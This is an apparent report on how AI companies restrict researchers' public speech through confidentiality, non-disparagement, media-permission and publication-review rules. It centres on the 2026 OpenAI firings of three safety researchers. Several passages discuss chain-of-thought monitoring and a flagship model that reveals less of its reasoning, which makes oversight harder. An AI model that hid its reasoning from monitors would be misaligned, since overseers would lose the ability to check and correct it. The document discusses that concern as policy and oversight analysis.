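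But this interest is in how a statement is presented, and a company could satisfy most of it with a fair and modest request that researchers say they are speaking for themselves. Marks had already said that he was posting in a personal capacity and not on behalf of Anthropic before he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that researchers have only methods that "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Anthropic cannot sensibly treat a belief as damaging when an employee states it if it treats the same belief as leadership when it comes from Amodei.

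Chughtai's post shows that the difference in content can be small. He called for pacing AI development "to a speed that society can handle", which is very close to what Amodei had just asked for, and he thought the world could still navigate AI safely. He wrote this about two months after leaving Google DeepMind, while working for BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety. People leave jobs for many reasons, so his timing is weak evidence about what Google would have allowed him to say as an employee.

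An Anthropic researcher who would rather every company stopped, including Anthropic, shares chief executive Dario Amodei's worry about the pace of AI development but wants a stronger remedy. Anthropic could worry that legislators will mistake the researcher's demand for the company's position and dismiss its more moderate request as well, and it has a real lobbying interest in preventing that. However, a demand for a halt may just as easily make a request for a slowdown look reasonable, and the researcher can again remove most of the confusion by saying whose opinion it is.

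At Nvidia or Meta the conflict is real and the company stands to lose more, but the argument that audiences mistake the employee for the company is weakest here. Nobody who follows the news would think that a Meta researcher calling for a halt was announcing Zuckerberg's policy. The company would still be embarrassed if the public learned that one of its own experts thinks its plans are dangerous, and this may put off customers and encourage regulators. But the public would have learned something true, and an employer needs a better reason than these consequences to stop a researcher from speaking about a danger to everyone.

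A company has better reasons to limit public criticism by some employees than by others. An employee whose job is to put Meta's case to legislators can't do it well after saying on a podcast that the case is wrong. The same remark doesn't conflict with a safety researcher's job, which is to find dangers. But if the researcher spends months attacking the company's strategy, executives may stop speaking candidly in meetings the researcher attends, and colleagues may wonder whether their own remarks will turn up in the next interview. An employer is entitled to care about that loss of trust, though a friendly aside seems unlikely to cause it.

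### Speech before a share offering

According to Nolan, Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026 and was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing its own offering, which had been pushed back towards 2027. When a company is preparing an offering, its lawyers usually tell everybody to say as little as possible, for legal reasons.

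Section 5 of the US Securities Act of 1933 bars anyone from offering shares to the public before the company has filed a registration statement, and strictly limits written offers after that. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, interprets "offer" broadly, so the term can cover publicity that stirs up interest in the shares without mentioning them. When *Playboy* ran an interview with Google's founders just before the company went public in 2004, Google reprinted it as an appendix to its prospectus.

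The law is meant to stop companies from promoting their shares before investors can read about the risks. A researcher who says that the race is reckless is doing nearly the opposite. The theory that Hubinger's post is fear marketing complicates this slightly, since saying that a product could kill everyone also implies that it is powerful, and a cautious lawyer might prefer to avoid such statements. But few investors would see "we do not have a plan" as a reason to buy shares.

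Prior approval may even make the company's position worse. The Commission's Rule 169 lets a company that is about to list keep releasing the routine factual information it has always given customers and suppliers. The rule does not protect forecasts, and it treats a communication as the company's own if the company approved it beforehand. A company that vets its researchers' opinions about extinction may therefore turn their private forecasts into corporate ones. It could more easily disown a remark that a researcher made personally and without clearance.

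Lawyers also worry that researchers will contradict the company's prospectus. If a prospectus implies that alignment is under control and a senior researcher has said otherwise, investors who lose money can use the researcher's statement as evidence in a lawsuit. The proper remedy is an accurate prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus already warned of an existential threat, so an employee who repeats that warning does not contradict it.

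All this can justify a temporary limit on what employees say about the company's finances, prospects and unreleased products, and a request not to discuss the offering at all. The period usually ends 25 days after the shares go on sale. It can't justify a permanent rule about opinions on the industry. It also doesn't explain the podcast restrictions that Nanda described in 2025, because Google's shares have traded publicly since 2004. Regulation FD, which restricts selective disclosure by public companies, applies mainly to senior officials and to staff who regularly talk to investors. Hubinger and Marks both posted during Anthropic's preparations for listing, so either the company's lawyers did not think the law required silence or nobody consulted them.

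### Academics, engineers and government scientists

Several professions have written rules for people whose opinions carry weight because of where they work. Universities are the most permissive. Many American universities have adopted the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors drew up with an association of colleges. Under it, academics who speak as citizens should be free from "institutional censorship or discipline". In return they should be accurate, show appropriate restraint and make every effort to indicate that they do not speak for the university. A 1964 statement by the professors' association protects long campaigns as well as passing remarks, because it bars a university from dismissing someone for an opinion expressed as a citizen unless the opinion clearly demonstrates unfitness for the post.

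In England, the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 has since August 2025 required universities to secure academics' freedom to voice controversial or unpopular opinions without risking their jobs, privileges or chances of promotion. A researcher who leaves University College London for Google DeepMind loses this protection. The difference has a rationale, because a university is supposed to house people who disagree and has no single product to defend. But AI companies compete with universities for researchers, publish in the same journals, and benefit when the public sees their staff as scientists.

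Engineers are a closer match in one respect, since most work for private companies. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires them to put public safety first and to be faithful agents of their employers. They may publicly express technical opinions based on knowledge of the facts and competence in the subject, but generally may not reveal an employer's information without consent. If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. The code would allow a safety researcher to say that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. It gives less support for saying "every company should stop", which is partly a political judgement. The code also binds only engineers, not their employers, and most AI researchers don't have an engineering licence.

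Rules for US government scientists address this mixture of science and policy. Under a scientific-integrity order that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration adopted in 2011, its scientists may speak freely to the media about scientific matters based on their official work. They may also go beyond their findings and offer personal opinions on policy, as long as they make clear that these are not the agency's views. Under ethics regulations for the whole federal executive branch, an employee who speaks or writes privately may give an official title as one of several biographical details, but may not use it to suggest that the agency endorses the opinion. These protections are not especially secure, since an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise their scientific-integrity policies. Public employees also have constitutional arguments that private ones lack.

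An AI company could still adopt the same division between personal and official statements. The guest on the technical podcast would explain the paper, say that the race is reckless and that stopping would be better, and add that this is a personal view. The company would keep control of its official statements and confidential information. But this rule would also allow a researcher to give long interviews against the industry at weekends, so an employer who wants to limit those interviews needs another reason, such as the loss of trust among the researcher's colleagues.

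## The agreements, permissions and reviews that limit speech

AI companies limit what researchers say through contracts researchers sign when they join or leave, and through rules that apply while they work there. Most of these limits have ordinary purposes, such as keeping a model's design from competitors, but some can also restrict researchers who reveal nothing secret. A convenient way to identify these is to check whether they would restrict the sentence from the test cases, "I think this race is reckless, and I would rather every company stopped, including mine".

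### Confidentiality agreements

A researcher usually signs a confidentiality agreement when joining a company. It forbids disclosing the company's non-public information, which at an AI company includes model designs, training methods, unpublished test results and release plans. The agreement normally still applies after the researcher leaves. The company can discipline or dismiss a current employee on its own initial judgement that they have broken the agreement. To get damages from a former employee, or an order to stop the disclosures, it has to go to a court or an arbitrator.

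In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a revised policy on raising concerns, which it said it still distinguished from revealing trade secrets. Current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation. The company justified this partly by its technology's importance to US national security.

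The test sentence doesn't breach an agreement like this, because it contains no inside information. But if the interviewer asks why the researcher thinks so, and the real reason is a test result they saw last week, they have to offer a different, public reason or give none. Confidentiality therefore leaves a researcher free to state an alarming opinion but often unable to defend it, which makes the opinion easier to dismiss.

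### Non-disparagement and OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising a company, even with public facts or opinions. Companies usually ask for one when somebody leaves, in exchange for severance pay. Someone who has signed could breach it just by saying "including mine", the explicit wording that Soares prefers. Leaving those words out is less risky, because the criticism of the company is then only implied, and lawyers could argue about whether that is a breach.

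*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, reports that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) if they refused to sign an exit agreement or later broke its terms. The agreement permanently barred them from criticising OpenAI, doing anything that might harm its finances or reputation, or mentioning that the agreement existed. Vox reported that in two cases the company gave people only seven days to sign.

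Daniel Kokotajlo had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly on forecasting, when he resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. On 11 May he confirmed on LessWrong that the equity he expected to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, but he was free to disclose that the exit agreement existed because he had not signed it.

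Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known the papers contained such a threat, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units and never would. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees who had already signed it, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them.

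If the memo is accurate, OpenAI kept people quiet without carrying out the threat. This is a chilling effect, in which people stay silent because they fear punishment, even though nobody has punished them. AIWI traces the threat to equity to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Former employees' silence before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they approved of the company. Only five have publicly said that OpenAI released them, but people with no wish to criticise OpenAI have little reason to announce their release.

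Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. After people raised this in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. That commitment presumably covers a former employee who calls for every AI company to stop, but it offers less protection to someone who attacks Anthropic's commercial conduct.

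The penalties can be large. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, wrote a critical memoir about the company, now Meta. The Future of Life Institute records a British MP's statement that she faced a $50,000 fine each time she breached an order Meta had secured barring her from disparaging the company. Meta responded that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. Whether such agreements are enforceable depends on the applicable law, but few individuals could afford to risk such fines to find out.

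### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo's refusal led to a wider campaign. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. They should create an anonymous process for raising concerns.
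3. They should support a culture of open criticism.
4. They should not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The third principle protects the test sentence. According to the letter, it lets employees raise concerns about the technology in public, provided that they protect trade secrets. The fourth principle requires much more of a company, because it covers disclosures like the one in the sixth test case, where a researcher reveals an alarming test result. A company could consistently accept the third principle and reject the fourth.

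Six of the signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The company had withdrawn its threat to equity about two weeks earlier, so something else must have worried them, perhaps their prospects at work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. He was still leading his team there more than a year later, when he defended limits on interviews in the exchange with Soares. It is mildly reassuring that he kept his position, though the letter asked for better procedures, not for anyone to stop building AI.

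An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to a telephone line for staff to report concerns anonymously. The line met part of the letter's second principle, which also called for anonymous routes to regulators and to an independent organisation.

### Interviews, podcasts and personal accounts

Media permission is a company's consent for an employee to speak in interviews, on podcasts and in similar settings. The press office normally decides on each invitation separately and can withdraw consent later. It can also set conditions, such as seeing the questions beforehand, having a press officer listen in, or checking the recording and asking for cuts before release.

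A company with the right to make cuts can deal with the first test case without punishing anyone. The researcher says at the end of a technical podcast that the race is reckless, the press office asks the host to cut the remark, and listeners hear a relaxed conversation about interpretability with no way of knowing that anything is missing. The host can refuse, but may then find it harder to book another guest from that company.

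Google's published code of conduct has long required employees to get authorisation before discussing the company's business with the press, and to check with their manager and the communications department before accepting a speaking engagement. These rules control who appears for Google and do not mention opinions about AI. But the press office has wide discretion, and can turn down an outspoken researcher because the timing is bad or someone else would suit the programme better. Media permission rules are the easiest of the instruments to apply to a brief statement, because an employee who speaks without permission has broken a rule even if the statement contains no secret or insult.

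Social media rules are usually looser, because employers can't approve every post in advance. Under Google's code, staff should not disclose confidential information online or give the impression that they speak for the company. A researcher could post the test sentence under that rule by adding that it is a personal view.

How a company interprets the rule matters as much as its wording. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, then at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, posted his own ranking of AI models for coding, which included xAI's unreleased Grok 3. He says the company told him to delete the post or lose his job because it considered the model's existence confidential, although Musk had already discussed Grok 3 in public. De Kraker resigned. Only his account is public, but if it is accurate, xAI applied a confidentiality rule to what was essentially an opinion.

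### Publication review

Researchers at most AI companies have to submit papers and official blog posts for review before publishing them. Research managers check the quality of the work and look for information that would help competitors, while lawyers and communications staff look for legal and public relations problems. Reviewers can approve the text, ask for changes, delay it or block it. An author who publishes without approval risks discipline, but having a paper blocked is usually a sufficient penalty in itself, since the paper may represent a year's work.

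Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI, gave these constraints as one of his reasons for leaving in October 2024. In an essay about his departure, he wrote that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. He also wanted more independence and to work on problems that affect the whole industry. His account is credible because he wasn't hostile. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable in industry, but they had become too much for him.

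Other accounts describe reviewers who cared how findings would look. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had added a review of "sensitive topics" that required researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams. It also reported that a manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one paper. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One current employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with rivals. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that his team was under pressure to advocate for the company.

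Some of these accounts come from former employees, and people whose papers were approved without trouble rarely contact journalists. A company also has a legitimate interest in withholding methods that competitors could copy. But publishing a comparison unfavorable to Gemini doesn't reveal those methods, and the public would want such results from a safety team.

Publication review can easily remove the test sentence from a paper's conclusion, and the reviewer may be right that it doesn't belong there. Review limits forum comments less, and Leo Gao's remark on LessWrong drew more attention than most papers' conclusions do. Review does the most harm to long, careful arguments backed by evidence, the kind of criticism companies say they prefer.

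### Contact with outside safety groups

Some safety researchers work closely with outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research, non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A company may specify which employees can talk to these groups, what they can share and which channels they can use. Managers and security staff apply these rules, and employees who break them can lose their jobs.

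Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had frequent contact with outsiders. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that all three had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", according to the Journal's report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Tomek Korbak said the company told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and had messaged Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher on that investigation, through both OpenAI's internal Slack and the encrypted app Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

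Korbak, Wang and Balesni described the rules very differently in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI had a clear rule against sharing secrets but no settled rule about how to message an investigator it had invited in. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had supposedly mishandled, so their former colleagues have to guess what it was.

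Mikita Balesni's account is more troubling for anyone who wants to share only opinions. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that, according to Balesni, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If so, the company objected at least partly to how much he talked to those organizations. Balesni also says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. The article is an opinion piece by people who help whistleblowers. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for speaking out.

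The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The closest thing to an answer that OpenAI has published is *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). It covers a programme in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine parts of OpenAI's safety work from inside the company. The terms differ by organisation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, and that Transluce may deal only with researchers OpenAI has approved in advance.

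Apollo's terms also require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who contacts it but is not on the approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no industry standard for such programmes exists yet.

Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the arrangement. This right is valuable because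 readers will at least know that something is missing.

There are decent reasons for these conditions, since OpenAI has secrets to protect and an assessor who publishes office gossip as fact could do real damage. But the conditions make the programme a poor route for a worried employee who wants to stay anonymous. A researcher who is not on the list and thinks a training run should stop can't properly discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. The terms also apply to assessors rather than to staff in general, so they don't settle whether an OpenAI researcher can safely message a friend at METR about the pace of AI development.

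In October 2026 Anthropic gave its staff a clearer instruction, telling them to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). An employee told to share by default, with a list of exceptions, has much less to guess about than one who must work out what counts as an approved channel. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space and access to internal systems, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

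### What the companies' published policies protect

Most of what AI companies have published about employee speech concerns whistleblowing, which means reporting a danger or a breach of the rules. A policy that protects such reports may not help a researcher who says on a podcast that every company should stop, because that is an opinion rather than a report.

AIWI found that in January 2026 OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. It also cites the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute scored companies out of 10 on whether they say that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic scored 10, OpenAI and Google 7 each, and Meta and xAI 0. The scores predate the disputes of autumn 2026 and measure companies' public promises, which may differ from their behavior.

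Meta and xAI have published no such safeguard for either reports or opinions. Employees there have to rely on the law and their managers' goodwill, and the cases of Wynn-Williams and De Kraker suggest that this goodwill may be unreliable.

Google had not published its full whistleblowing policy by January 2026. Its code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report possible violations of the code, and ends by telling employees to speak up if they see something that isn't right. Its instructions on public statements cover permission and how to avoid appearing to speak for Google. The code doesn't guarantee that a Google DeepMind researcher who calls for a halt will keep their duties or be allowed another interview.

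By January 2026, Anthropic had shared details of its whistleblowing policy and promised to publish it in full. Its decision to drop non-disparagement terms goes further than protecting whistleblowing reports, because it also frees departing employees to criticise the company. For current employees, the evidence comes mostly from what the company allows in practice. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, both senior researchers, said alarming things in public in September 2026, but tolerating their statements does not commit the company to tolerating similar ones from junior researchers.

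OpenAI's policy covers concerns about AI safety, the law and company rules, and forbids harassment of or retaliation against employees who raise them. It confirms employees' right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. AIWI warned that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, and that the policy does not clearly make investigations independent of the company's lawyers, HR staff and executives.

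OpenAI came closest to protecting employees' public expression of opinion in its statement of 9 October 2026 about the three dismissals. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reported the company as saying that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that it does not terminate employees for raising concerns. Korbak had earlier written that he was happy to be allowed to complain about OpenAI in public, so the company probably did tolerate a good deal of public criticism. But a statement on X is easier to abandon than a written policy, and OpenAI promised only not to dismiss people for raising concerns, so it could still refuse permission for the next podcast appearance.

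## Dismissal for an opinion and dismissal for breaking a rule

### From a warning to a dismissal

OpenAI could keep its promise not to dismiss anyone for raising concerns and still dismiss a person who had raised them, if it did so for disobeying an instruction. Nanda expected a dispute over a podcast remark to go roughly this way. He was guessing how large companies generally behave, not describing a case at Google DeepMind.

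According to Nanda, a researcher who says on a podcast that stopping would be better will probably be advised not to do it again. If that doesn't work, or if the remark causes enough trouble, the press office stops approving the researcher's interviews. The researcher risks dismissal only by giving interviews anyway after the company has said no, and the remark itself is "not the fireable offence", he wrote. He expected the real process to be messier, since the company might let a subtle remark pass and nobody may notice an obscure podcast. Even open defiance might not end in dismissal, because firing people is a lot of trouble, especially in Europe.

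He doubted that such a dismissal would cause as much of a stir as Daniel Kokotajlo's and Leopold Aschenbrenner's departures from OpenAI in 2024, because he thought it would be much more reasonable. Soares objected to an earlier step, calling it "really sketchy" for a company to stop researchers from discussing their work in public because of a casual remark, even after a warning. The two largely agree about what would happen, but disagree about whether the researcher has done anything to deserve the first penalty.

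Nanda also thought that losing a job this way was "pretty different" from losing it for one's beliefs. The distinction has some merit, because a researcher who gets a warning doesn't lose their salary over one remark. They know what will happen next and can decide whether another interview is worth it. Refusing a direct instruction also worries most managers whatever the subject, since they will wonder what else the person will refuse to do.

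But a researcher can choose between silence and dismissal in both situations, so that choice can't be what distinguishes them. Companies don't fire people for beliefs they keep to themselves, so even if a company fired everyone who said that AI development should stop, its researchers could keep their jobs by not saying it. Nanda's distinction therefore depends on exactly what the company told the researcher to stop doing.

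### What would make an instruction neutral

A company might require employees to get the press office's consent before giving any interview. An employee who breaks that rule has ignored a procedure that applies equally to an interview about chip prices. Another company might forbid employees to tell an interviewer that AI development should stop. The only way to break that rule is to express the opinion, so firing an employee for breaking it means firing them for the opinion.

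Nanda's sequence leads to a case between dismissal for an opinion and dismissal for breaking a rule. Shortly after a researcher appears on a podcast, the press office forbids that researcher from giving more interviews. The instruction doesn't mention AI policy, but the company would never have given it if the researcher had praised its strategy. If the researcher then goes on another podcast and loses the job, it is true both that the company acted over an unauthorised interview and that the sequence began with an opinion.

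American courts let the government restrict the time, place and manner of speech if its reasons have nothing to do with the message, the restriction closely fits an important purpose, and people keep other good ways of saying the same thing. Private companies don't have to pass this test, but it is a sensible way to judge their instructions.

An instruction is more neutral if it covers every subject and every employee. A rule about interviews is more neutral than a rule about "inflammatory opinions", Nanda's phrase for what his imagined campaigner expresses. Whoever applies the second rule has to decide which opinions are inflammatory, and will seldom decide that optimistic ones are.

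A dismissal for breaking a rule is also easier to distinguish from a dismissal for an opinion if the company wrote the rule down before the dispute began. A rule introduced the week after an embarrassing podcast looks like a response to it. Written instructions also prevent later arguments about what a manager said, and a manager who has to type "please stop saying that the race is reckless" may notice that the instruction restricts an opinion.

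A company that enforces a general rule only against its critics has in effect banned criticism. How a company enforces its rules therefore matters more than whether the stated reason for a dismissal is an opinion or a broken rule, but it is harder for outsiders to see.

The researcher should also keep some other way to say the same thing publicly. An order to stay off podcasts still allows a post on a personal account, but an order that also covers posts, letters and conference talks bans the opinion, however neutrally the company words it. Nanda's sequence meets this condition fairly well, because he thought companies cared much less about a provocative tweet than about an unapproved interview.

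These features can be used to decide the test case of a researcher who repeats one sentence on a podcast after a written instruction to stop. The dismissal would be for the opinion if the instruction was to stop saying the sentence. It would be mostly for defiance if the instruction was to stop appearing without approval, colleagues who skip approval get the same instruction, and the researcher could have posted the sentence instead. The case is harder if the company withdraws permission from one person because of one remark, which is the most likely version given Nanda's account. The company would then have a real procedural complaint, but it would have created the offence by penalising an opinion.

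No public case matches Nanda's sequence, in which a podcast remark leads to a dismissal. Companies that have dismissed outspoken researchers have usually cited the researchers' handling of information or conduct at work, as OpenAI did in October 2026.

### The three researchers and the leak inquiry

By the autumn of 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had all criticised the industry or their employer in public. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent, Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, and Wang had warned about speeding towards AI that improves itself. According to the letter in which Korbak and colleagues later described their dismissals, Wang had coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown, and 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the petition that made the word popular.

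Most of their work, though, was about monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought, the written steps in which it reasons. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a position paper arguing that companies should keep this kind of monitoring possible. Wang and senior figures from several AI companies were among the co-authors. thezvi describes Korbak as one of the more outspoken people inside OpenAI about how hard it had become to monitor Astra, the company's newest flagship model.

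In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid models that reason at length without writing down the steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times carried, that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

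Meanwhile, Korbak was arguing about METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry with Korbak on the team, and METR brought in Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs.

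On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he said he too feared a race towards models nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak.

The company's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni told the Journal that the investigators suspected Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the Journal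 broke the story on 1 October.

### The reasons each side gives

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. It did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. He and Balesni also say that company leaders cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

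Balesni understood the complaint that he talked too much to outside safety groups as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He invited the company to write to the three of them directly with any specific concerns, but predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual" (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

Wang's case was different because OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, that she asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier, and that its IT staff never did. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, the letter says, told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, it is hard to see what Wang did wrong unless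 OpenAI objects to what she did with something she read, and she says she shared nothing.

OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. It first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and told KJZZ, reporting for NPR, that each had broken policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also promised to be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, which implies that it doesn't think the three made mistakes of that kind, and said that it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

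In the letter they published on 8 October, the researchers deny that any of them was the source for The Information. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits for models that can't be monitored. This argument has some force, though someone in their position might have hoped that publicity would help. Greenblatt told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters. His denial covers the leak, but not whether OpenAI staff told him anything they shouldn't have.

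The three also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say the company never raised with them. They worried that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext for cutting off METR. They asked the company to let outside auditors in as promised, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and give staff clear rules for working with outsiders. OpenAI's leaders replied that they strongly agreed with these recommendations.

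### What happened after October

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies.

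The letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what is in dispute. It also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two other employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models and were told that the tests had to move fast. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar in August but does not appear to have published a reply to this one.

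OpenAI announced its programme of outside assessors three days after the deadline. METR was one of the four groups, so the dismissals did not end that relationship. But the assessors got much narrower access than the "employee-like" access Altman had promised in September. One outside researcher complained to NPR that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack. According to thezvi, all three dismissed researchers saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, and that he had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all.

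This account suggests a possible motive for OpenAI to remove him, since he was pressing it to honour an expensive promise. But Balesni gave this account after the event, and many employees press their companies to do things without losing their jobs.

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three researchers after an internal investigation, that Korbak was authorised to deal with METR, that he and Balesni messaged Greenblatt on Signal, and that Wang had access to an executive's inbox. They disagree about whether any confidential information reached someone who should not have had it, whether the rules at the time clearly forbade what the researchers did, and whether their advocacy influenced the decision to fire them.

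Nobody outside the company knows what OpenAI thinks each of them disclosed, what the further breach of trust was, or what happened to the other employees whom the investigators questioned. The source of The Information's story is also unknown. Some of this may stay unknown, because messages that have disappeared can't be used to prove a leak or to clear anyone of one.

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI and Google

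In April 2024 OpenAI fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it wasn't clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

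He gave his version two months later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He had written a memo saying that OpenAI's defences against foreign spies were inadequate, and shared it with colleagues and some company leaders. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to board members too. HR gave him a formal warning. The company later fired him over a document about preparing for AGI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive, and that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him that the security memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

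OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". The company said the dispute was about handling information, while he said it was about an internal complaint.

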